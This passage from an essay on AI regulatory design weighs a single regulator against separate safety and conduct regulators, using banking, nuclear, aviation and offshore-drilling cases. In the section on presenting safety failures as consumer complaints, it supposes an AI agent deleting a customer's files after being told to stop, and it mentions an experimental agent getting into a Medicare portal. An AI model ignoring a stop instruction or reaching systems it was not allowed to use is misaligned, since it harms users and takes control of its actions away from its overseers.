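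Countrywide applied in December 2006 to turn its bank into a thrift. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) approved the application the following March, which put the bank and its parent under the OTS alone, according to the agency's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007). American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) put the assets involved at $88.9 billion. The OTS oversaw both soundness and compliance with consumer protection law, so Countrywide could escape its old supervisors in both areas by changing its charter.

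Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator specialising in housing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the causes of the 2008 crisis for Congress, found other reasons in the company's internal papers. One briefing paper called the OTS "not as intrusive" as the Federal Reserve and noted that it rarely did extensive on-site examinations. The chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote that the Federal Reserve was troubled by "pay options", mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow, while the OTS was not.

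The OTS had its own financial reasons to want to supervise Countrywide. It depended on fees from the firms it supervised and competed with other regulators for the largest firms, as UPI (2008) reported. Countrywide's fees would cover about 5% of its budget. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, already paid for 12–15%, according to the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010). In an email, the OTS's director called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent".

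Countrywide's switch to the OTS can't explain most of its bad loans, because the mortgage market froze only months later. Countrywide had built up its risky lending under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which weren't strict supervisors either. Rivalry between regulators probably did more harm by slowing new rules. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that opposition from the OTS helped delay joint guidance on risky mortgages by almost a year. The OTS then gave its thrifts extra time to comply. One of them, Washington Mutual, calculated that compliance would cut its loan volume by 33%.

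In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress abolished the OTS, kept the other bank regulators, and made switching between them harder. The *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* explains that a bank generally can't change its charter while under a significant enforcement order. This restriction blocks the most worrying switches without merging any regulators.

The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* points out that Northern Rock failed even though it couldn't choose its regulator. That is a good reason not to blame the whole crisis on competition between regulators, but competition may still have made American supervision worse.

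### Can switching be good for the public?

*Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) found that competition between bank regulators had some benefits. Some examiners want a "quiet life" and discourage banks from changing strategy, because a new line of business takes more work to assess and they may be blamed if it fails. A bank that can switch regulators can escape such examiners. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003. Among banks that had not recently merged, returns generally stayed the same or rose after a switch, and the risk of failure did not increase.

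*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) is less reassuring. American examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and supervisors usually begin to demand corrections at 3. Among national banks rated 3, about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better rating at their next examination, compared with one third of those that kept their national charter.

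To test whether the new regulators were lenient or had simply accepted the healthiest applicants, Rezende used the fees that regulators charge. These depend partly on a bank's size but don't rise evenly with it (New York's jumped at $50 million of assets), so some banks could save money by switching, for reasons unrelated to their health. Rezende still found that switching improved ratings. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were also more likely to fail. Colonial Bank left the OCC for a state charter in 2008, while the OCC was pursuing a downgrade, and failed the next year.

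Rosen and Rezende could both be right. Suppose a bank that deserves a rating of 3 switches regulators and receives a 2. Its loans are no riskier than before, so the switch hasn't made it more likely to fail. But it is more likely to fail than other banks rated 2. The harm is that its new supervisor may not demand corrections. Rosen's data also end before the 2008 crisis, when much lending that had looked profitable went bad.

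Rosen's argument applies to AI. A safety regulator that had no rival and wanted to avoid trouble might reject an unfamiliar but safer way of training models. But a right of appeal would let a lab challenge that decision without letting it choose a more lenient regulator.

### The same rules under different supervisors

Choosing a regulator benefits a firm only if regulators apply the same rules differently. Two studies found large differences in how regulators applied the same rules to firms that could not choose their regulator.

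A 1994 law led federal and state supervisors to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings the two gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the supervisors alternated on a schedule, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

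Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal decisions. Banks held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal supervision, and some began adjusting their accounts up to six months before the federal examiners arrived.

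States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures. A bank was 40% more likely to fall into severe distress later if the gap between its past state and federal ratings was one standard deviation wider. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that leniency caused the distress. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when they lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

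Federal and state supervisors both oversaw these banks every year until they began taking turns. The banks' ratings then improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, which suggests that supervision had become more lenient. A legislature should therefore be wary of saving money by having a federal safety body and a state office take turns examining a lab.

*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) examines a similar difference in conduct regulation. In 2012 the Dodd-Frank Act moved investment advisers managing $25 million to $100 million from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, to state regulators. The rules stayed the same, including the duty to put clients' interests first. Charoenwong and colleagues compared these advisers with larger ones that stayed under the SEC, and with advisers of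 the same size in New York and Wyoming, where the transfer did not apply.

Complaints against the transferred advisers rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year relative to the others, or 30–40% of the average rate. Poorer service from advisers is a likelier explanation than state regulators being better at uncovering misconduct, because the increase was largest where those regulators had the fewest resources, and among advisers far from the regulator's office or with a history of complaints. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the transfer also changed the SEC's workload.

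Neither study compares a split by objective with a single regulator, but they show that a good law is not enough if a weak agency enforces it. New York's AI office and California's emergency office could easily enforce similar reporting duties very differently.

### Choosing a tester

A lab covered by both California's and New York's laws must comply with both, whereas Countrywide could switch from one set of supervisors to another.

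The closest AI equivalent to Countrywide's choice may come from private testing. Two of the bills in Congress would have independent organisations test models, and Illinois will require private audits. If a lab could choose and pay its tester, testers doing the same job would compete for labs' fees, and the government would rely on evidence from a tester the lab had picked.

The small number of frontier labs makes this worse. When JPMorgan Chase moved to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue, according to Rosen's 2005 article. A testing company with three labs as clients could lose even more if one of them left. The regulator could assign testers and pay them from a common fund. Or it could let labs choose their testers but forbid them to switch while serious findings remained unresolved, a restriction like the one in the Dodd-Frank Act. Either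 remedy would work with one regulator or two.

### Staying below the threshold

Many proposals define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such thresholds miss some capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that would have triggered a Californian bill vetoed that year. Models of this kind also perform better when they have more time to work on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing power used during that time.

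What counts as training is also unclear. Suppose a lab uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate artificial data for it. The total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> is over the threshold, but the model is exempt if the law doesn't count the operations used to generate the data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that labs may exploit such ambiguities and that states may resolve them differently, though they don't document a lab exploiting one.

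One proposal is to cover companies instead of models, for example based on their annual spending on AI research or computing. A lab would find it harder to hide a billion dollars of spending than to reclassify part of a training run. It could still try to split itself up. A lab with $600 million in revenue, for instance, might move a $200 million business into a sister company to get below a $500 million threshold. The law can prevent this by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies, as California's does.

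Merging the safety and conduct regulators wouldn't fix a bad threshold for safety oversight, but it might help a little with labs just below the threshold. A single regulator would already deal with those labs as consumer businesses and might notice if one had an unusually capable model. Under a split, such a lab might have a conduct regulator but no safety regulator.

### Calling it research, or keeping it inside

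Suppose a law requires safety tests before a lab "deploys" a model. A lab could give a new agent to 50,000 outside users, call it a research preview and claim it hasn't deployed anything. The word would be just as vague with one regulator as with two. A clearer rule would require tests before a model gets outside users or internet access, whatever the lab calls the project.

A lab could also avoid a law about releases by not releasing its best model. It might use that model internally to write software or design its next model, and sell only a weaker version. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal was experimental, so a rule limited to released products would not have covered it, although there is no sign that OpenAI kept it internal to avoid regulation. Tests before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would require, would close this gap. A conduct regulator could do little about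 internal use, because an internal model has no customers.

A lab that publishes a model's weights might argue that it no longer provides a service and that whoever runs a copy is responsible for it. The conduct regulator might then have to pursue hundreds of small companies, while the safety regulator couldn't recall the copies. Safety duties therefore need to apply before publication. Labs also publish weights to attract users and help outside researchers, so publication alone isn't evidence of evasion.

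### Presenting a safety failure as a consumer complaint

A split would give labs one way to choose the easier regulator that a single regulator would partly prevent. For example, an AI agent might delete a customer's files after the customer tells it to stop. The lab could then give a refund and tell the conduct regulator that it has fixed a software fault. That may be fair to the customer, but the safety regulator would never learn that the agent ignored an instruction to stop.

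A single regulator would have the authority to investigate both problems, though its complaints team might also accept the lab's description and close the case. With two regulators, the law should let each act on the same facts, so that a lab can't choose its regulator by how it describes the problem. A settlement with the conduct regulator also shouldn't prevent the safety regulator from investigating. Otherwise a lab could settle quickly over refunds to avoid a longer inquiry into its training methods.

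### Moving to another state or country

A lab could move its headquarters or its training to a place with weaker rules. This achieves little if the law applies to every lab that serves local customers. A lab that left Europe, for example, would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act to sell its models there.

The threat of losing market access is weaker against a lab that keeps its most capable model to itself. Suppose a lab trains such a model in a country with no safety regulator and uses it only for its own research. Other governments could restrict the lab's existing products, but they would have no release to block and might not know the model existed. They would need an agreement with the host country to let inspectors in, regardless of how they had divided safety and conduct regulation at home.

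## Is one regulator or two harder to capture?

A lab that can't choose its regulator can still try to influence the one it has. An official may go easy on a lab because it is a likely future employer or because a minister wants it left alone. Capture rarely involves a bribe. Separate safety and conduct regulators are harder to capture than a single one only if each can act when the other won't and nobody controls both.

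### Paying for silence

Economists usually model capture as a deal in which a firm gives a regulator cash or favours to keep quiet about something that would cost the firm money. The government can prevent the deal by offering the regulator a larger reward for reporting honestly, but these rewards cost public money.

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) found that dividing monitoring between regulators can make collusion with a firm cheaper to prevent. In their model, the firm has private information about several parts of its business, and each regulator monitors only some of them. A regulator can't tell exactly how much its silence is worth to the firm, because that depends partly on what the others find. To be sure the firm will accept, it has to ask a low price, so the government can outbid the firm with a smaller reward for reporting.

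The result assumes that regulators make only these safe offers. An official who could go to prison if the firm refused and reported the offer would probably be that careful, but one who only hints at wanting a job has less to lose and might ask for more.

Pierre Boyer and Jorge Ponce applied the idea to banks. *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture* (Boyer, 2013) models a bank with two risks, one to itself and one to the wider financial system. Each is low with probability α and high otherwise. If a risk is low, its supervisor finds proof of that with probability ε. A committee that wants only the public good sets the bank's rules and the supervisors' pay, but it knows only what supervisors report. A low-risk bank earns extra profit while the committee thinks it may be riskier, so it will pay to keep the proof hidden.

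*Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform* (Boyer and Ponce, 2012) concludes that society does better with divided supervision when capture is a concern. Suppose a bank gains $10 million if two pieces of evidence stay hidden and $2 million if only one does. A single supervisor with both pieces can sell silence worth $10 million. If two supervisors have one piece each, and one of them reports honestly, the other's silence is worth only $2 million, so smaller rewards can keep them honest.

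The same numbers show how the protection could fail. Once one supervisor has sold out, the other's silence is worth the remaining $8 million.

The model is only loosely related to the split between safety and conduct. Both of its risks are prudential, and its bank hides that it is safe, whereas a lab would usually want to hide a danger. Boyer also notes that a second agency may cost too much, that a single supervisor may get better information, and that separate units inside a central bank are another way to divide the work. There is also little evidence from real regulators. Fraccaroli, in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, observed that the case for sharing bank supervision between two bodies had rested on theory and anecdotes.

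Automatic referral between the safety and conduct regulators protects against capture. If both have a report of an AI agent deceiving customers, a lab gains little by persuading only one of them to ignore it.

### What the odds look like

Suppose any regulator has a 20% chance of being captured over ten years, and capturing one doesn't change the chance of capturing the other. If a lab needs both regulators' approval to release a model, a dangerous release gets through only if the lab has captured both. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, compared with 20% for a single regulator.

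Most proposals to split oversight give each regulator an exclusive mandate, so an honest conduct regulator couldn't block a dangerous model if the safety regulator were captured. If each regulator independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance that safety oversight is captured is still 20%, and the chance that at least one of the two is captured is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

That doesn't make exclusive mandates worse than a single regulator, because capture affects an average of 0.4 mandates under either design. A single regulator loses both mandates 20% of the time, while two specialists lose both only 4% of the time but lose exactly one 32% of the time.

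Giving both regulators a veto would also block more useful models. If each honest regulator independently blocked a useful model by mistake 10% of the time, at least one of them would block it 19% of the time. A veto over enforcement can also protect a company. Britain's PRA can stop the FCA from acting against a bank in some circumstances, so a captured PRA could protect the bank from an honest FCA.

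All these figures change if the same politician controls both regulators. In the middle column of the table, there is a 10% chance that a president disables both at once. Otherwise, each regulator has a one in nine chance of capture by other means, which keeps its total risk at 20%.

| Chance of capture | No shared control | Some shared control | Complete shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety regulator | 20% | 20% | 20% |
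| At least one regulator | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| Both regulators | 4% | 11% | 20% |

Some shared control over the two regulators almost triples the chance that both are captured. If the control is completely shared, a second regulator adds no protection, even if each has a veto.

### Two agencies under one president

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the FTC, the main federal regulator of labs' conduct. By law, a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld this protection for the FTC.

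The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it, so that voters can hold the president responsible for what agencies do. The Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies as executive power. An AI safety regulator would need at least some of those powers, so a president could presumably dismiss its head too.

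The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that similar protections at dozens of agencies now look legally doubtful. The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove a Fed governor while her case continued. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says the Court cited the tradition of keeping central banking away from politics.

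Congress probably couldn't protect an AI regulator by putting it inside the Fed. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that Congress may not give the Fed powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

Separate federal safety and conduct regulators would both answer to the president. A president who wanted labs left alone could replace the leaders of both.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or a supermajority that would need a vote from the minority party. Either rule could slow the agency down. Both would also do more to restrain a president who wants an agency to act than one who wants it to do nothing. A president who wants inaction could fire the minority members and leave their seats empty, and the rule would then prevent the agency from acting.

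A state with powers over the same labs is a better backup against presidential control than a second federal agency. No president can dismiss California's attorney general or the head of New York's financial services department, and the three bills now in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. States may face political pressure of their own, particularly California, where several of the largest labs have their headquarters.

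### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The recent history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) shows how a government can disable a conduct regulator without abolishing it. Congress created the bureau in 2010 to protect people who use financial products such as mortgages and student loans, and left other agencies to check whether banks were sound. It funded the CFPB through the Federal Reserve so that the bureau wouldn't depend on yearly votes in Congress. The Supreme Court removed the director's protection from dismissal in 2020.

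In April 2025 the Trump administration sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which would have left about 200, according to Michigan Public's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* (2025). A three-judge appeals panel allowed the layoffs that August by a vote of two to one. The full appeals court later threw out that ruling and agreed to rehear the case, Law & Crime reported.

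The administration also tried to cut off the CFPB's funding, which comes from the Fed's "combined earnings". Government lawyers argued that the Fed had no such earnings while it was running at a loss. Judge Amy Berman Jackson called this a "transparent attempt" to cut off the bureau's funding, Fortune (2025) reported. On 30 December 2025 she ruled that refusing to request the money violated her earlier order protecting the CFPB, according to Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction*. By September 2026, three judges had ruled against the attempt, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

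The administration's newer plan would cut the CFPB's staff from 1,174 to 556. On 19 June 2026 the full appeals court refused to let the plan start immediately and sent it to Judge Jackson, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). The plan was still in litigation on 1 December. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) notes that the June order did not settle the main question of how far a president can shrink an agency without Congress.

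Despite these victories in court, the bureau has almost stopped bringing cases. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau used to start between 8 and 56 cases a year, but it has started only one since changing its priorities. Almost 40% of its staff retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026.

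The bureau said it aimed to reduce the burden on firms and respect the legal limits on its authority. Its acting director, Russell Vought, told a House panel that it shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*. An administration may fairly say that voters chose these priorities, but Congress has kept the bureau's consumer protection mandate, and one new case is very little enforcement for an agency of its size.

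Judges could block mass layoffs and order the bureau to request money, but they didn't make it open investigations. Protected funding prevented the bureau from closing but didn't ensure that it stayed active. Being separate also made it an easier target, because the administration could shrink consumer protection without weakening the agencies that keep banks solvent. But the head of a combined regulator could have shrunk consumer protection less visibly.

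### Pay, careers and access

Labs can also influence a regulator without a politician's help. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Ordinary US civil service salaries stop at about $200,000. US financial regulators pay more, but nowhere near $1 million.

An examiner earning a fifth of what a lab would pay might well hope to work for one later. That could make the examiner lenient, or eager to impress the lab by finding faults that are hard to spot. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state bank examiners were lenient because they hoped for banking jobs. But bank examiners have thousands of possible employers, while a specialist in testing frontier models may have a dozen. Waiting periods before examiners can join a lab would reduce the temptation, but would also make examiners harder to recruit.

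The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that labs also decide what outside testers can see, granting access one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. A testing body that published an embarrassing result might get the next model late or not at all. A legal right to examine models would fix this better than merging or splitting regulators.

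These pressures fall mainly on safety staff. A consumer lawyer can find work in almost any industry, and can gather much of the evidence from customers and advertisements without a lab's permission. A conduct regulator that covers the whole economy also depends less on the labs than one that deals only with them. This is a modest argument for keeping the two regulators separate, and merging them wouldn't change where safety examiners hope to work next.

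### A FINRA for AI

Several people have proposed an industry-funded body that could offer salaries closer to those at AI labs. Their model is FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which has more than 3,000 member firms and which the SEC oversees. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a version for frontier labs in April 2026, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Google published a similar framework in June, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published his own in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC. The article, which Claims Journal also published as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI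 and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal.

| | Thomas's July design | Google and Hassabis | Plan linked to Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Levy on companies that sell computing power | Industry | Unclear |
| Board | Independent majority, with industry members elected by the labs | Independent technical experts | Unclear |
| Supervisor | Agency built from part of CAISI | Federal government | SEC |
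| Enforcement | Examinations and lighter penalties by the body, major penalties by the supervisor | Review up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first and later a condition of US release | Unclear |

The Bessent plan could still change when Bloomberg reported on it. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not reviewed it. The three bills in Congress would instead put the regulator in the Commerce Department.

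Thomas's proposal is the most detailed. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. An independent candidate would need majority support from both groups to join the board. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Because the body would be a private non-profit, the president couldn't dismiss its leaders. Thomas considers this the best protection from changes of government available after *Slaughter*.

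That protection is only partial. American courts don't let a private body impose binding rules without government approval, so under Thomas's design the supervisor would approve the rules and budget and could veto new board members. The president could dismiss the supervisor's head, and a hostile successor might reject the budget, much as the Trump administration tried to withhold the CFPB's money. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons when it makes or edits rules, and would let courts review disputes. Those safeguards might not stop it from delaying approval.

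The design gives each body some ability to act when the other fails. The supervisor could write its own rule if the industry body missed a deadline, and could penalize a lab directly if the industry body did nothing. The two would face different pressures, since the industry body would depend more on the labs and the supervisor more on the president, so they should be less likely to fail together than two agencies under one president. But labs lobby presidents too, and an administration that wanted faster AI development might welcome a lenient industry body.

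FINRA handles both customer protection and systemic risk, whereas the body Thomas proposes would handle only catastrophic risks. Consumer and privacy regulators would keep their current responsibilities, so his proposal would in effect split oversight by objective, with a partly private safety regulator.

### The case against an industry-funded body

The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts that a FINRA-style body could work, but compares its industry funding with that of credit rating agencies before 2008. Companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, investors relied on those ratings, and many mortgage investments with excellent ratings failed. An independent board majority may not be enough, because members' interests can shift towards the industry over time. The article recommends keeping AI companies' money away from whoever defines what counts as safe.

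Foreign governments may be reluctant to accept test results from a body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust a body that tests for the dangers labs and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A separate conduct regulator could deal with privacy, but not with most of the other complaints.

Britain's pensions scandal, which happened under self-regulatory organisations, is also discouraging. Thomas acknowledges failures in American finance, including Bernie Madoff's investment fraud and a 1994 scandal over how dealers quoted share prices, but argues that a new body could learn from them.

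Thomas replies that any regulator can be captured, and that labs already influence policy through private lobbying. An industry body would at least make some of this influence public. A dozen labs would also be easier to watch than the thousands of brokers FINRA oversees, though each lab would have far more power than a typical broker.

Thomas also expects labs to want their rivals inspected. That seems right when a rule burdens one lab more than another. But a rule that slowed every lab equally, such as a limit on automating AI research, would give none of them much reason to push for its enforcement. An independent majority would matter most for rules of this kind.

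Between April and July, Thomas changed two parts of the proposal that would have given individual labs more influence. The first version gave every lab a board seat and funded the body through labs' fees. The second has labs elect their representatives and funds the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This spreads the cost more widely, but Google is both a frontier lab and one of the largest sellers of computing power.

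Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages by letting it pay high salaries, funding it through the industry and exempting it from slow procedures, but says Congress has never given a regulator all three. That is a good reason to doubt that Congress will, but it doesn't show that a private body would be better than an agency that had them.

### Sunstein's public commission

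Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, would create a public regulator instead. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposes a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate labs, require regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. The law might generally require it to weigh costs and benefits when making rules. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license labs or be funded by them.

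Labs would have no seats on such a commission, so they would have less direct influence over it than over an industry body, while the president would have more. Sunstein would prefer an independent commission but thinks Congress probably can't create one after *Slaughter*. As a partial substitute, the president could promise publicly not to remove members without good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, though breaking it might be embarrassing.

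Such a promise wouldn't bind the next president, or stop any president from filling vacancies with people who don't want to regulate. Having several commissioners would still help while they kept their seats, because one who objected to a lenient decision could publish a dissent. But a president who ignored the promise could fire the dissenters, as Trump did at the FTC.

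## When does one body fail because it plays several roles towards a lab?

A regulator may go easy on a lab even if nobody lobbies it, because another part of its work depends on the lab's goodwill. A testing institute might need early access to the lab's next model, or a ministry might be counting on the lab to build a data centre. These conflicts come from a body's roles, so they can arise whether its objective is safety, conduct or both.

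### Eight roles, and the pairs that clash

Suppose a lab is developing a new model. One part of government is a promoter of the industry and offers the lab cheap land for a data centre. The army is a customer for the model, and government scientists are research partners who help the lab design a safeguard. Other officials act as standard-setters, who write the security rules, and testers, who check what the model can do. A licensor decides whether the lab may release it. If something goes wrong, an investigator finds out why, and an enforcer can fine the lab or make it withdraw the model.

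One body can hold many of these roles together without trouble. The pairs below are riskier.

| Roles held together | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Promoter and licensor | Delaying a dangerous model counts as a failure in the body's other job |
| Customer and enforcer | A penalty could interrupt a service the government relies on |
| Research partner and tester | Staff judge a safeguard they helped to design |
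| Tester by consent and public critic | The lab can respond to a damaging result by withholding its next model |
| Standard-setter and enforcer | Officials overlook a danger because their own rule failed to cover it |
| Licensor and investigator | Finding that the model was unsafe means admitting that the approval was a mistake |
| Investigator and enforcer | The lab's engineers say less, because their answers could lead to a fine |

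None of this requires bad motives. For example, an institute might test six of a lab's models each year by agreement and find that one has weak safeguards. If it publishes the result, the lab may fix the model but refuse to hand over the next six. An institute that cared only about safety might reasonably raise the problem in private. But if it made the same decision every time, the public would never hear about a bad result.

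### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

From 1954, American law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and licensing the reactors. In 1956, its expert committee on reactor safety considered a plan for an experimental reactor near Detroit and wrote that there was not enough information to be sure it could operate there without danger to the public. The commission let construction begin anyway, and at first kept the committee's letter from the public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

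In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. Public trust fell further in the early 1970s, when hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's researchers doubted the systems would work as promised. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The conflict of roles was a major reason for the split. Another was that the White House wanted one agency to lead energy research because of the oil crisis.

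The new regulator had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it inherited most of its staff from the old one. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator's work, and that its preoccupation with licensing new plants left too little attention for the safety of existing ones. During the accident, a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

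That second finding matters for AI because a safety regulator with no duty to promote the industry could still spend most of its time approving new models. It might then have too few people to study near misses involving models already in use.

### A safety agency inside a promoting ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had a safety mandate but belonged to the economy and trade ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so a safety official's next manager might be in charge of expanding the industry.

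In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulatory agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency had neither ordered TEPCO to fix this nor told the public. In the early 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked power companies to draft the explanation of why they didn't need to prepare for a long power cut.

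The agency had also done promotional work itself. In 2011 a power company disclosed that the agency had asked it to get supporters to attend a public meeting about a new type of nuclear fuel.

Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with a regulator attached to the environment ministry. The new law also restricted staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power. This rule may matter as much as the change of ministry, because it stops officials from regulating an industry that their next employer wants to expand.

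### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar duty to promote aviation until 1996. A ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida that May, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of protecting the airline. Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's mandate and made safety its highest priority. But legislators said they mainly wanted to correct the public's perception of a conflict and weren't asking the FAA to change how it was organised. The FAA still had a legal duty to encourage the development of aviation.

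Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft while relying heavily on Boeing employees to act on its behalf. American regulators had used such delegates for decades, since no government could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But by the time of the crashes, an FAA office of about 45 people was overseeing roughly 1,500 delegates at Boeing.

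The House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had seen potential undue pressure.

The committee also reported that in December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It may honestly have thought these instructions were enough. But it was also reviewing its own approval, and grounding the aircraft would have meant admitting the approval was wrong.

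The 1996 reform changed the FAA's legal purpose but did not make it less dependent on Boeing's engineers. An AI regulator with no duty to promote the industry could easily have the same problem. If it had 40 staff and relied on tests run by the labs' own employees, it might be unable to tell when a lab's evidence was incomplete.

### What did the structure of the Minerals Management Service explain?

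The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the usual example of an agency that failed because it had several roles. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that his department would divide the agency. The department opened a separate revenue office that October, and a year later it put leasing in one bureau and safety in another.

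Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, thinks this explanation blames structure too much. His book *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) challenges it for the MMS, American bank supervision before the financial crisis and Japan's nuclear agency. The dissertation behind the book, which has the same title, contains the detailed history of the MMS (Carrigan, 2012).

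The Interior Department created the MMS in 1982 largely because the US Geological Survey, a scientific organisation, had neglected royalty collection, which was costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. The department therefore gave the MMS separate divisions for revenue, based mainly in Colorado, and offshore work, based mainly near the Gulf. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) notes that this distance had already reduced the conflict between the two jobs, which is partly why Carrigan doubted that a further split was the answer.

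The distance between the divisions also caused problems. Royalties depend on how much oil leaves a well, but the people who visited the platforms didn't work for the division that collected royalties. Carrigan found that for most of the agency's history, its main problems were in collecting revenue, and that poor coordination caused them. Before the spill, reformers wanted to bring more of the work together. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, their proposals might have put all the government's minerals work in one body.

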